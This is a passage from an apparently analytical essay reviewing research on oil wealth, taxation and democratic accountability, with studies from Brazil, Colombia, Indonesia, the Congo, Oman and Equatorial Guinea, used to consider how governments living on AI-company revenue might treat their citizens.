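| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 3.51% | 0.74% |

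Until 1980, oil made almost no difference to how often countries democratised. After 1980, countries below the 100-dollar mark democratised more than twice as often as those above it, at rates of 3.70 and 1.56 per cent a year. At the 500-dollar mark, the ratio was nearly five to one. If the annual rates were constant over the 22 years from 1981 to 2002, a country below the 100-dollar mark would have had a 56 per cent chance of democratising, and one above it a 29 per cent chance. At the 500-dollar mark, the chances would have been 54 and 15 per cent.

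Most of the gap opened because much of the world without oil went through a wave of democratisation, while producers above 100 dollars democratised about as rarely as before. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (2021) describes a similar finding by Nathan Jensen and Leonard Wantchekon for 46 African countries. Resource dependence made little difference there before about 1990, when nearly all the countries were autocracies anyway, but it began to matter once the end of the Cold War brought pressure for reform. So oil seems to have helped existing autocrats resist pressure that brought others down, which is a narrower claim than that oil makes countries autocratic.

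The result also holds with fixed effects, but its size depends heavily on the year chosen for the break. Andersen and Ross calculated the effect of an extra 2,618 dollars of oil income per person, a typical difference in their data. Over five years, it lowered the democracy score by 1 point out of 100 with a break in 1980, and by 4.7 points with a break in 1984. Even with the later break, oil explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in democracy within oil-producing countries. Andersen and Ross think these estimates are too low, because the figures average autocracies, where oil matters, with democracies, where it seems not to.

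Other fixed-effects studies have also found a curse. Silje Aslaksen, whose work Smith and Waldner also summarise, estimated that a 10 per cent rise in the value of oil relative to GDP eventually lowers political rights by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Gaps in the data don't explain the result either. Secretive autocracies publish few figures, but when researchers estimate the missing ones statistically instead of leaving those countries out, they still find a curse that begins after the 1970s.

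### Who received the rent

Andersen and Ross think oil began to protect autocrats because governments began to receive the rent. Until the 1970s, a few large Western companies, nicknamed the Seven Sisters, controlled most of the oil trade outside the West. Their contracts with host governments heavily favoured the companies, which also set the prices for trade between their own subsidiaries so that most of the profit went to the parent company. A ruler with enormous oil fields could therefore receive only part of what they earned.

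This changed within about a decade. Demand for oil outpaced new discoveries, the exporting countries began to act together through the OPEC cartel, and prices jumped in 1973–74 and again in 1978–79. Nearly all the exporters in the developing world seized the foreign companies' assets, and seizures peaked between 1973 and 1976. Governments that did not seize assets could still demand better contracts. Bernard Mommer, cited by Andersen and Ross, estimates that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. Many rulers also used the new state oil companies to hand out jobs and contracts, and to keep those dealings secret.

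If this reading is right, the political harm comes more from the state capturing the rent than from oil itself. Oil had been important in Venezuela, Iran and the Gulf for decades, but the difference between oil states and other countries appeared only after governments took over the rent. This timing is the strongest evidence in the cross-country statistics that ownership matters.

The evidence is still circumstantial. Andersen and Ross say they cannot prove the link because they lack reliable data on when each government gained control. They used the same break year for every country instead. In the published abstract, they are also more cautious about the earlier period than in their manuscript, and say only that Haber and Menaldo "might be correct" about it.

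Another difficulty is that the rent and the government's share of it grew at the same time. Suppose the rent on a barrel rose from 2 dollars to 10 while the government's share rose from 50 to 98 per cent. The government's income per barrel would rise from 1 dollar to 9.80. The larger share alone would have raised it to 1.96, and the larger rent alone to 5. The shares are historical and the rents are hypothetical, but the example shows that the price boom may have raised rulers' income more than nationalisation did. Similarly, if AI rents grew fast enough, a government could come to depend on them without seizing a company or even raising a tax rate.

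### When production falls

If oil revenue keeps autocrats in power, losing it should weaken them. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, examined 36 countries whose oil production per person peaked between 1960 and 2019 and then fell for at least ten years. They tracked each country's democracy score from ten years before its peak to twenty years after, removing the average trend of the whole group.

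Before the peak, the scores followed that trend. Fifteen years after the peak, they were about 9 points above the trend on a scale of 0 to 100. The gain was about 13 points in the 22 countries that peaked after 1980. In the 14 that peaked earlier, it was 8 points, which was not statistically significant. Among the countries that peaked after 1980, the six largest producers gained about 20 points and the others about 14, though with so few countries the difference could be due to chance.

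Events after the peak broadly followed the order that rentier theory predicts. Government revenue began to fall a year later and was down by about 10 per cent of GDP after ten years. Pro-democracy protests became more common and elections more competitive. Governments did not respond with more killings or torture, and both were much less common after about a decade. Andersen and colleagues infer that rulers were unable or unwilling to crack down.

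Coups, wars and uprisings might have affected both oil production and democracy. Andersen and colleagues identified 13 countries that had such an event, or an economic crisis, around the time of the peak, and the main result held when they left out all 13. Production and revenue do not always peak together, which is a harder problem. Saudi Arabia's production per person peaked in 1974, just as high prices were making its government rich. The weak result for early peaks may therefore be due as much to prices as to foreign ownership.

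The improvement also looks smaller in a comparison with 106 countries that have no oil. The democracy gap between these countries and the oil producers that peaked after 1980 had grown steadily until the peak. It then roughly stopped growing, but the producers remained much less democratic. A state that lived on AI rents might see even this change only if cheap competing models reduced its income.

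### Private owners at home

The Seven Sisters took most of the rent out of the producing countries, so the early oil era is a poor guide to what happens when rich private owners live in the country. *Oil Is Not a Curse* (2010), by Pauline Jones Luong and Erika Weinthal, studies this more directly by comparing Russia, Kazakhstan, Azerbaijan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan. All five inherited Soviet institutions but made different choices about who would own and run their oil and gas industries after 1991.

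Jones Luong and Weinthal concluded that oil does harm where the government dominates the industry. A government that owns the wells can take the money, but one that faces strong private companies at home has to agree on taxes with them. Both sides then benefit from clear rules, because the companies want to know what they will owe and the government wants them to stop hiding profits. In Russia, where private citizens acquired much of the oil industry in the 1990s, this bargaining contributed to a major tax reform in the early 2000s.

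Five countries are a small sample, and better tax rules are not the same as democracy. Russian politics became less free in the years after the reform. The government also broke up Yukos, one of the largest private oil companies, and the state company Rosneft acquired its main production unit in 2004. Domestic private ownership led the state to bargain over taxes with a few very rich people for a time, but it did not stop the state from taking oil assets back.

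Evidence from the United States also suggests that private ownership offers incomplete protection. Ellis Goldberg, Erik Wibbels and Eric Mvukiyehe studied politics in American states as far back as the late 1920s. As Smith and Waldner report, the three found that states with more oil and coal income had lower taxes and less competitive elections for governor, with larger winning margins and better results for incumbents, even though private companies owned the industry. A state government can tax private producers and keep its voters' taxes low, so it can benefit from the rentier effect without owning the wells. These states are probably a closer parallel to AI in America than Saudi Arabia is. Electoral competition in these states weakened, but they remained democratic.

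### Countries that were already democratic

Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, used the synthetic control method. They compared each country that found oil with a weighted mix of other countries, choosing the weights so that the mix closely matched the country before the discovery. Any later gap between the two is the estimated effect of oil. They found that oil usually reduced democracy in the long run, but that countries that were already highly democratic largely avoided this decline.

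*Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability* (Caselli and Tesei, 2011) looked at changes in resource income rather than discoveries, and found the same result for democracies. Among autocracies, it found the most damage where the regime was only moderately entrenched. Rulers who already had almost complete control became no more autocratic when the money arrived, presumably because they had little left to take away.

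These findings are only partly reassuring for rich democracies with AI companies. Broad democracy scores can miss changes like those in the American states, where elections continued but became easier for incumbents to win. None of these studies can show whether a democracy would be as resilient if it no longer needed most of its citizens as workers.

### Weak states and insecure leaders

Menaldo (2016), in *The Institutions Curse*, argues that weak institutions lead countries to depend on oil, whereas critics of oil claim the reverse. Building a modern, diversified economy takes a capable state. A weak government, which may struggle even to collect income tax, turns to oil and minerals as the easiest sector to develop. Menaldo therefore attributes both the country's oil dependence and its bad politics to its old institutions. He thinks oil helps such countries by paying for development they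 would otherwise lack.

This objection is strong against Ross's original comparison but weaker against the later work, because fixed effects remove the influence of institutions that were always weak. A state that was weak in 1965 was usually still weak in 1985, so this weakness cannot easily explain why oil states and other countries diverged around 1980. Reverse causation could also make oil look good for democracy, since Andersen and Ross note that rich democracies invest far more than other countries in extracting their resources. They suspect this explains some of the positive association between oil and democracy before the 1970s. Menaldo could still be right that oil has raised living standards.

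Mahdavi (2014), in *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?*, studied 65 oil producers between 1945 and 2005 and found that leaders were more likely to set up a national oil company when prices were high, when parliaments and other institutions placed few limits on them, and when other countries had recently done the same. State ownership was therefore partly a result of autocracy, which complicates any claim that it caused autocracy to last. The influence of other countries helps Andersen and Ross's argument, though. A leader who nationalised because others had shown that it was safe was responding to events abroad, so a change in domestic politics is less likely to explain both the nationalisation and what followed.

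In a later book, *Power Grab* (2020), Mahdavi distinguishes between owning an oil industry and running it. He argues that insecure leaders are the most likely to take over production, because they need money quickly and worry less about losing efficiency in later years, when they may not be in power. More secure leaders tend to leave production to private companies and bargain for a larger share of the profits. If Mahdavi is right, the governments that took over production were already in more danger than others, so a simple comparison between the two groups would understate how much the takeover helped them survive.

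Other scholars have questioned the role of a leader's insecurity. Bauerle Danzman, in *Book Review Roundtable*, suggests that companies may refuse to renegotiate with a leader whom they expect to fall, leaving seizure as his only way to get more money. In the same roundtable, John Duffield objects that Mahdavi's statistics use the age of a regime as a proxy for its insecurity. The Iranian monarchy was old when the shah took control of the oil fields in 1973, and Iraq's comparatively stable Baathist government nationalised oil after its short-lived predecessors had not. Jones Luong and Weinthal had also argued that leaders who face serious challengers are unlikely to nationalise. High prices and weak limits on the executive are therefore better supported as causes of nationalisation than a leader's fear of losing power.

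### How much depends on the Gulf

Smith and Waldner think the political resource curse is mostly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Elsewhere the record since the early 1980s is mixed. Latin America's oil producers became democracies, and Indonesia and Mexico democratised at the end of the twentieth century after decades of authoritarian rule. Most African producers moved some way towards democracy and then stalled.

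Smith and Waldner's explanation for the Gulf is survivorship bias. Small principalities such as Kuwait and Qatar might not exist as independent states without oil. A similar principality without oil would probably have become part of a larger neighbour, so it does not appear in the data. Researchers therefore have no good comparison for Kuwait and end up using countries that were never much like it. When Smith and Waldner correct for this, they no longer find a curse, and they even find signs that oil has helped some new democracies last.

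The Gulf monarchies strongly influence the most extreme figures. Eleven countries had an oil income above 500 dollars per person in 1970, and six of them were Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The transition rate of 0.74 per cent after 1980 is probably due in large part to these six. They have less effect on the study of falling production because it compares the same countries before and after their production peaked. Andersen and colleagues repeated it without Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Angola, and without the five most democratic countries, and the result hardly changed. Oil revenue therefore also seems to have helped autocrats outside the Gulf, but probably by less than the global averages suggest.

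Smith and Waldner also complain that researchers use "curse" for different outcomes: a country becoming less democratic, an existing autocracy lasting longer, or any government with oil becoming more stable. The evidence is best for oil helping autocracies survive. It is much weaker for oil turning democracies into autocracies, the possibility that matters most for the United States.

### Seizing or taxing AI companies

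In the early oil era, most of the rent went abroad rather than to the ruler or a local elite, so the period doesn't show that citizens are safe as long as private companies keep the rent. The main AI companies are based in the state that could tax or seize them, and many of their owners live there. If the government leaves them the rent, they can spend it on politics at home. If it takes the rent, it gains the independence from taxpayers that oil exporters gained in the 1970s. Russia before and after the break-up of Yukos is a closer precedent for this choice than Iran or Saudi Arabia in the 1950s.

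Foreign ownership also protected the oil companies for a time. Mexico lost oil exports after it nationalised in 1938, and Iran faced an embargo after 1951 and then a coup with Western support. Both cases gave other rulers a reason to hesitate. An AI company whose own government wanted to seize it would have no foreign power to protect it and would depend on courts, legislators and voters. Mahdavi's results suggest that such limits on the executive make nationalisation less likely, so the company would be safest in a country whose democracy was already healthy.

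Seizing an AI company would also be riskier for a government than seizing oil was. The shah gained control of production in 1973, but Western companies still controlled much of the selling, and he had trouble turning the oil into steady income. A government that took over an AI company could lose researchers, customers and foreign suppliers, and an AI model loses value much faster than an oil field if nobody improves it. Taxation avoids most of these problems, and evidence from the American states suggests that it can also make a government less dependent on its voters.

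Menaldo's objection applies in reverse to AI. Weak states may end up with oil because they can develop little else, whereas frontier AI companies have emerged in places that already had strong universities, deep capital markets and large technology industries. Comparing countries with and without AI rents could therefore make the rents look harmless simply because most countries with them started with better institutions.

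## Natural and randomised experiments: windfalls, taxes and accountability

Researchers can avoid much of this problem by comparing towns or people in the same country, because they share a constitution, courts and national press. In a natural experiment, a rule or an accident gives some towns more money than others for reasons unrelated to their politics. In a randomised experiment, researchers decide by lot who pays a tax or who hears about a windfall. With both methods, researchers can test directly whether people watch tax money more closely than other public money, which they can hardly do with national statistics.

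### Larger transfers to Brazilian towns

Brazil's federal government shares part of its tax revenue with towns according to their population bracket. A town with 10,189 inhabitants is in a higher bracket than one with 10,188 and should receive more, although the two are otherwise alike. *The Political Resource Curse* (Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues, 2012) compares towns just above and just below seven such thresholds, a method called regression discontinuity. Some towns received more or less than the rule prescribed, so the study uses only the differences in revenue that the rule could explain.

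This money was a windfall for the towns. It was their largest source of revenue, at 40 per cent, while local taxes brought in 6 per cent in towns with fewer than 50,000 inhabitants. Since 2003, federal auditors have visited towns picked by public lottery. Brollo and colleagues used the audits of 1,202 towns to measure corruption, and also recorded how educated the mayor's challengers were and whether the mayor was re-elected. The table gives their estimates of the effects of a 10 per cent larger transfer.

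| Outcome | Change in percentage points | Change relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Any irregularity, including possible bad administration | +4.7 | about +6% |
| Severe irregularities only | +7.3 | about +16% |
| Challengers with a college degree | −2.7 | about −6% |
| Mayor's chance of re-election | +4 | about +7% |

These figures are from a draft. Brollo and colleagues reported the same two main findings, more corruption and less educated candidates, when they published the study in 2013.

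Their explanation is that voters can see the services a town provides but not what the mayor steals, so they judge his competence by the services. If a mayor steals 10 from a budget of 100, the town gets services worth 90, and he looks about 10 per cent less competent than he is. If he steals 10 from a budget of 200, he looks only 5 per cent less competent. A larger budget therefore makes theft safer. It also makes office more attractive to people with poor prospects elsewhere, and a mayor who faces weak challengers can steal more and still win. In line with this, when auditors had exposed a mayor as corrupt, voters seemed to punish him less severely in towns just above a threshold.

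None of this requires the money to be a windfall. A mayor whose budget had doubled because of local taxes could hide a theft just as easily, unless taxpayers watched more closely. Brollo and colleagues compared more money with less, not windfalls with taxes, so their results only partly support the idea of a rentier effect.

Oil money has had similar political effects in parts of Brazil. In *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026) studied 939 coastal towns over four elections between 2000 and 2012. A federal formula divides royalties from offshore wells partly using lines drawn out to sea from each town's coast. The wells are far from land, and a single port city services nearly all of them, so most towns get the royalties without the jobs and business that usually come with oil.

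In towns that had collected little local tax before the oil money arrived, a one-standard-deviation increase in royalties raised the mayor's chance of re-election by about 6.5 percentage points, or 22 per cent. The effect was statistically significant only in towns that collected less than about 4 per cent of their GDP in tax, roughly 60 per cent of the sample. Mayors in these low-tax towns used the money to hire more staff and spend more on administration. Their campaign spending and voter turnout also rose, which suggests they were buying support.

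Bhavnani and colleagues use local tax collection to measure the strength of a town's institutions. They found a similar pattern when they instead counted the local councils that supervise schools, public security and planning, though they advise caution because their data on councils begin after the oil money did. But high tax collection might also mean that more residents felt they were paying for the town government and monitored it. A country with good auditors and courts could stop taxing its workers without much harm if institutions make the difference, but not if residents' tax bills do.

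The evidence of corruption and patronage is a stronger reason for concern than the higher re-election rate. A higher rate is not necessarily bad for democracy, especially in Brazil, where mayors lose unusually often. Ross notes that windfalls have also kept elected local officials in office longer in Argentina and the United States, and says that whether this is anti-democratic is a matter of interpretation.

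### What the money bought

Caselli and Michaels (2013), in *Do oil windfalls improve living standards?*, studied how Brazilian oil royalties affected residents. They compared towns with different amounts of oil output, and checked town halls' reported spending against household surveys and administrative records. Oil towns received more revenue and reported spending more on public services. Yet social transfers, infrastructure, services and household income rose less than the reported spending implied, if they rose at all. In the 2009 version, they also used news reports and federal police records, and found more allegations of illegal acts involving mayors where oil output was very large.

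Other windfalls have done more good. Stephan Litschig, whose work Brollo and colleagues discuss, used the same population thresholds to study the 1980s and found that larger transfers raised spending on schools and improved literacy. VoxDev's *Oil wealth and public investment in Ecuador* describes research in which oil royalties had little or no effect on the schooling of Ecuadorians born in the early 1980s but a clear positive effect on those born after about 1995. Windfalls can evidently benefit residents, though sometimes only after years, so the Brazilian oil towns are not a reliable guide to how windfalls affect living standards in general.

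They also don't explain why the money achieved so little. A town hall with few competent staff might waste extra revenue from any source. To show that the source matters, a researcher has to find towns that received both kinds of money and compare what each kind bought.

### Property tax and oil royalties in Colombia

Martínez (2016), in *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance*, made this comparison for Colombian towns between 2005 and 2011. The national geography institute revalues property in different towns in different years, and a revaluation sharply raises a town's property tax revenue. Martínez argued that towns had little influence over the timing. For royalties, he used changes in the world oil price, which Colombia is too small to affect. Oil towns received more money when the price rose, regardless of what their mayors did.

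Extra property tax raised school enrolment, improved water quality, and made it more likely that all of a town's poor residents had health insurance. Extra royalties had almost no effect on any of these, even though the law required towns to spend royalties on education, health and water until they met certain targets, and let them spend most of their property tax as they liked. In the draft, the effects of tax money were at least ten times as large as those of the same amount of royalties.

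Martínez found that differences in how much towns spent could not account for the result, and the oil towns showed no improvement even after seven years. These findings count against the possibility that careful mayors saved the oil revenue because it goes up and down, or put it into projects that take years to finish. The oil towns were not simply badly run either, because extra property tax improved services there too.

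The published version of *Natural Resource Rents, Local Taxes, and Government Performance* (Martinez, 2025) reports that higher tax revenue made disciplinary prosecution of the mayor less likely and higher royalties made it more likely, particularly for offences involving public spending. Colombian mayors cannot stand for immediate re-election, so the threat of losing the next election cannot explain this. Residents may have put pressure on them in other ways. In the draft, protests about public services became more common when property tax revenue rose and less common when royalties rose, but the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence that tax revenue improved services is therefore much stronger than the evidence that pressure from taxpayers caused the improvement.

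Martínez also cites mixed results from other countries. Lucie Gadenne found that Brazilian towns that joined a programme to modernise their tax collection improved their school buildings and equipment, while larger transfers made no difference. In Norway, Lars-Erik Borge and colleagues found that hydropower rents harmed the efficiency of local spending less than other increases in revenue. Norwegian towns are a better match than Colombian ones for a rich democracy with AI companies.

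Researchers also disagree about whether windfalls lead governments to tax less, which is the first step in the rentier argument. Brigitte Castaneda studied a legal change in Colombia that moved royalties from some towns to others. Towns that lost royalties collected more tax, though not enough to make up the loss, while those that gained royalties collected less and ended up with the same total income. Elsewhere, resource windfalls appear to have raised local tax revenue across 1,600 district municipalities between 2006 and 2018, perhaps because they strengthened the local administrations that collected it.

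### Oil and coal in American states

American states have far more power over taxes than Colombian towns. Goldberg, Wibbels and Mvukiyehe linked oil and coal income in these states to lower taxes and less competitive elections, but they had nothing like the Brazilian population rule to rely on. Much of the oil was in Southern states such as Texas and Louisiana, where the Democratic Party faced little competition for reasons that went back to the Civil War. Results on the resource curse in the United States also depend on the kind of resource, on whether the figures are annual or ten-year, and on whether researchers treat the South separately.

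Low taxes are the easiest part to see. James points out that four of the seven states without a personal income tax (Alaska, Nevada, Texas and Wyoming) are rich in resources. *Deep Determinants of Corruption?* uses federal convictions in all fifty states from 1976 to 2012 and finds that resource windfalls were associated with more corruption only in states that were already corrupt. This resembles the Brazilian finding that oil money helped mayors where institutions were weak.

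Lehrer and Raveh (2024) analysed more than 5 million television advertisements from elections for governor between 2010 and 2020. They found that a one-standard-deviation increase in resource windfalls led to about 10 per cent more negative campaigning, an effect the rentier argument does not predict. They argue that candidates fight harder for the office because it is more valuable when the governor has more money to spend. AI rents could have the same effect in a democracy, with voters seeing more political conflict even though they contributed little of the money at stake.

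### Watching tax money in Indonesia

Laura Paler tested the psychology of taxation directly in Blora, a district of Central Java with oil and gas. Canvassers visited 1,863 randomly selected adults in 93 villages in the months before the 2010 election for district head. *Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler 2013) describes how she combined an experiment on where the district's revenue came from with another on information about how it was spent.

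Everyone received money for their time. People in the windfall group got 10,000 rupiah, about a dollar, and kept it. The canvasser then laid out another 10,000 to represent the district's revenue per person and said that 8,000 of it came from central government, natural resources and similar sources. People in the tax group got 14,000, but the canvasser took back 4,000 as a mock tax and added 6,000 from other sources to make up the same district budget. Both groups ended up with 10,000 rupiah and saw a budget of the same size, so neither income nor the amount of public money could explain a difference in what they did next.

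The mock tax raised the share of people willing to monitor the budget by 5 percentage points. Participants could also say whether they were satisfied with the district government by posting a card to the candidates at a mailbox about ten minutes' walk away on average. People in the tax group were 6 points more likely to use the card to ask for better government. But they were no more likely to post a card at all, and no more willing to take part in politics on the survey measures.

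Half the participants also learned how the district had spent its money. Only about 30 per cent had gone directly on programmes and services for citizens, much less than most had assumed. The share who thought the government was doing worse than they had believed rose by 44 points, with similar increases in the windfall and tax groups. Paying the mock tax made people more inclined to look for information, but once they had it, people in the windfall group were just as ready to act on the bad news as people in the tax group.

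FORRT's atlas of replications records a 2022 check of *Keeping the Public Purse* that used Paler's own data and code and reproduced seven of eight claims. This supports her calculations but does not test whether other people would behave the same way. Her treatment also combined losing some money, hearing that taxes made up a larger share of the budget, and getting less back for what one paid. Survey answers suggest that the perceived share of taxes mattered most because it made people feel that the budget was theirs. Since 93 per cent of participants said their household had paid at least one tax in the previous year, the windfall group consisted mostly of taxpayers whom the canvasser had encouraged to think about other revenue.

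### Whether people see the money as theirs

Lucy Martin offers a different explanation based on loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing a dollar one has held more than missing out on one never held. In her experiments in Uganda, taxation made the participants with the most experience of paying tax about 30 per cent more willing to punish a leader who misused the money. In a survey experiment, taxation also made politically active Ugandans more willing to punish corruption.

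Martin, Brandon de la Cuesta, Helen Milner and Daniel Nielson found a much less clear pattern in six experiments in Ghana and Uganda, which compared taxes with foreign aid and oil revenue. Overall, the source of the money made little consistent difference to how far people would go to hold leaders to account. In related work, they argued that the sense of ownership matters more than the source. People who regarded a fund as theirs were more willing to act when someone misused it, and many Ghanaians and Ugandans regarded oil and aid money as theirs too. This counts against the simplest rentier argument, that people lose interest in public money because they did not pay it in.

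A government may find it hard to create that sense of ownership, though. *Public Resources and Accountability* (Alvarado and co-authors, 2024) reports a survey experiment in Peruvian districts that receive mining revenue. The experiment varied whether the money came from local taxes or mining and how strongly people felt it was theirs, while keeping the budget the same size. People's sense of ownership was easier to change for tax money than for mining money. But many people were hardly aware of paying taxes, which weakened their sense of owning the revenue. An indirect tax that nobody notices may therefore do little for accountability, even though the government depends on its citizens' spending to raise it.

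### A real tax in the Congo

Jonathan Weigel (2020), in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, studied a real property tax in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The provincial government sent collectors door to door to register properties and ask for the tax. A lottery decided which of the city's 356 neighbourhoods they would visit. For most residents, this was the first time the state had registered them or asked them to pay a formal tax.

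The campaign raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1 to 11.6 per cent. It also raised political participation by about 5 percentage points, or 31 per cent, measured by whether people attended a town hall meeting with the government or handed in an evaluation of its work. Taking part cost the average resident about a day's household income in time and money, so this measure was more demanding than Paler's postcard.

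Most people in the taxed neighbourhoods paid nothing, so anger over lost money is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Residents also came to see the provincial government as more capable and legitimate, and as having a greater duty to provide services. The tax collectors' visits seem to have convinced them that there was a government worth making demands on. Most of Paler's participants had paid taxes before, and they learned nothing new about the state's ability to reach them from 4,000 rupiah in a mock budget. This may be why participation rose in Kananga but not in Blora.

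Kananga's residents went from paying no formal tax to being asked for some, but AI would move workers in rich countries in the opposite direction, from paying a great deal of tax to paying little. People who have filed tax returns and voted for decades may keep their political habits after they stop getting tax bills. Their children, who would never have had a tax bill, would be more like the residents of the neighbourhoods that the collectors did not visit.

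### Which group an AI payment would resemble

If a government got its revenue from AI companies and spent it on services or monthly payments, most citizens would be like Paler's windfall group, because they would neither earn the money nor pay it in. They might also be grateful for it. In Algeria, telling people how they benefited from the state's oil-funded subsidies improved their opinion of the state's performance but had no clear effect on whether they intended to protest.

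A government could instead pass the money through citizens' hands. Suppose it has $12,000 of AI income per citizen and wants to spend $4,000 of it on public services. It can keep the $4,000 and pay everyone $8,000, or it can pay everyone $12,000 and then send them a tax bill for $4,000. Citizens end up with the same amount either way, but with the tax bill they see what public services cost them. Martin Sandbu proposed something similar for oil revenue in 2006. Paler's tax group was close to this arrangement, since the 4,000 rupiah its members gave up had come from the researchers a few minutes earlier. But they had received the money in exchange for their time and had just planned how to spend it, which probably made it feel more like wages than an AI payment would.

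Legal ownership might have a stronger effect than an extra tax bill. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, and James quotes a promise by Sarah Palin not to take "the peoples dividends". The promise suggests that voters see the dividend as theirs rather than as a favour from the state. Some proposals for sharing AI income would give citizens shares or a fixed claim on a fund, and the results from Ghana and Uganda suggest that people would guard money they saw as already theirs. But they might guard the dividend more closely than the rest of the budget, so a government could keep paying it on time while spending other AI income badly.

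Publishing how the government spends its money could make up for some of the lost attention, since Paler's windfall group reacted to bad news as strongly as the tax group did. But people who are less inclined to look for this information depend more on auditors and journalists to provide it.

### From a town to a whole state

All the natural experiments concern modest changes in revenue. In Brazil, a 10 per cent increase in transfers amounts to about 4 per cent of a typical town's revenue. Severe irregularities already occurred in about 46 per cent of towns. If the estimated effect of transfers on them held for large changes too, doubling the transfer would raise that share by 73 percentage points, to an impossible 119 per cent. The effect must level off somewhere, but comparisons of towns close to a threshold cannot show where. They are even less informative about a government that gets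 almost all its revenue from rents.

Institutions outside the towns also limited the damage. Federal auditors inspected Brazilian mayors, and a national watchdog could remove Colombian mayors from office. In 2013 Brazil's national government ended most of the mayors' discretion over oil royalties by requiring towns to spend them on education and health. A national government that relied on AI rents would have no government above it to check it, and it might gain influence over its own auditors and courts, so the local studies probably understate the danger in this respect. They may overstate it in others, because a rich country's finance ministry has more capable staff than a small town hall, and opposition parties and newspapers watch it more closely.

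The people in these studies also kept their jobs or other livelihoods. Oil royalties let a mayor collect less local tax, but the town still needed teachers and builders, and residents who disliked how it was run could move away and take their labour with them. Labour-replacing AI would weaken those forms of pressure while also changing where public money came from. The experiments in Indonesia, Uganda and the Congo measured how willing people were to hold leaders to account, but the theory of tax bargaining also depends on whether leaders have to respond. Citizens who felt strongly that AI income belonged to them would have a motive to defend it, but they would still need votes, courts or some other way to make a government give in.

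## Case studies: why oil states have treated citizens so differently

Citizens of most oil autocracies have had no free elections or independent courts they could use to make the government meet their demands. Some rulers built good schools and hospitals anyway, while others with as much money per citizen did not.

### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received just over $8,000 per person a year in resource rents between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and by 1980 each was ruled by an autocrat who would stay in power for decades. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares what happened to their people.

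| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler | Sultan Qaboos, 1970–2020 | Teodoro Obiang, since 1979 |
| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 | 9 | 109 |
| Regional average | 32 | 89 |

Child deaths fell by 94 per cent in Oman and by 59 per cent in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle keeps the oil money and the state hardly exists outside the security services. Eibl and Hertog call Equatorial Guinea's figures infant mortality. If that label is right, the gap is even wider, because infant mortality excludes deaths after the first birthday. But the comparison is slightly unfair to Equatorial Guinea, because its large offshore production began only in the mid-1990s, when Oman had already been exporting oil for more than 25 years.

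Oman's history is a better test, because the country changed course within a few years of finding oil. Sultan Said, Qaboos's father, hated debt and distrusted schools. "This is why you lost India, you educated the people," he told British diplomats. His 1968 budget gave 75 per cent of spending to defence, 1.3 per cent to health and 0.8 per cent to education.

By then he was fighting a rebellion in the southern region of Dhofar. It had begun in 1965, and more of its ordinary members joined because of hunger and oppression than because of Marxism. In 1968 its leaders adopted an openly Marxist programme and set out to overthrow the government of the whole country. A second group began organising in the north, and when it attacked the army there in 1970, Qaboos deposed his father with British support.

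Qaboos and the British agreed that Oman needed development to prevent a revolution. Government spending more than doubled by 1971 and rose by another 70 per cent in 1972. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 at the end of that year, and the number of schools from 3 to 68 by 1973. Qaboos could pay for this without neglecting the army. In 1975 he was still spending 45 per cent of a far larger budget on defence and security, and by 1976 he had defeated the rebels.

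### When fear makes a ruler generous

Eibl and Hertog think a ruler with oil money would normally prefer to keep it. He spends it on schools and clinics when an organised movement with popular support tries to take over the central government, because these services may win back the movement's supporters. A ruler without oil has the same motive, but he would have to tax the elite or spend less on soldiers to fund them. Separatists are harder to buy off because they want to govern themselves, and a ruler can pay off rivals inside the elite individually.

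To test this beyond Oman, Eibl and Hertog used a version of the synthetic control method to compare threatened countries with others that faced no such movement. They counted a country as oil-rich if it consistently received at least 500 dollars of oil rent per person. A movement counted as a threat if V-Dem, a research project that collects experts' ratings of political systems, recorded it as a substantial danger to the regime. The table gives the average difference over the 15 years after the threat began. Enrolment is in percentage points. Access to health care and basic schooling is on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means almost nobody goes without.

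| Outcome | Oil-rich, threat to central government | Oil-poor, threat to central government | Oil-rich, separatist threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary school enrolment | +15.0 | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| Primary school enrolment | +9.7 | −5.9 | −8.9 |
| Access to health care | +0.25 | −0.01 | +0.06 |
| Access to basic schooling | +0.22 | −0.09 | +0.36 |

Only the oil-rich countries with a threat to the central government improved on all four measures. Those estimates draw on 7 to 16 countries, depending on the outcome. A second statistical method gave similar results for everything except primary enrolment. Left-wing movements, which usually demand redistribution, seem to account for the effect, and Eibl and Hertog found no clear benefit from religious or far-right ones. They also did not find the effect when they replaced oil income with mineral income or foreign aid. Mineral income and aid were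 much smaller than oil income, so this may mean little, but it leaves open whether AI income would work like oil income.

Bad public services may provoke movements of this kind, although Eibl and Hertog argue that this would make later improvements harder to detect. Oman was also unusual in having British advisers who had pressed for development for years.

The claim that a ruler without such a threat will neglect his people has much weaker support. Drago and Laine quote Eibl and Hertog, who expect oil-rich regimes, all else being equal, to enrich a small elite and provide little welfare. But Eibl and Hertog assume this in their theory and did not test whether oil-rich rulers who face no threat provide less than rulers without oil. Equatorial Guinea therefore illustrates the claim but does not prove it.

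How much a ruler shares may also matter. *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) finds that sharing a large part of oil wealth with the population can prevent conflict, but sharing a small part can trigger it. Direct payments to people do the most to prevent violence, while transfers to local governments allow the highest consumption. By this reasoning, a small AI dividend could be more dangerous for a ruler than none.

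### Well provided for, with little say

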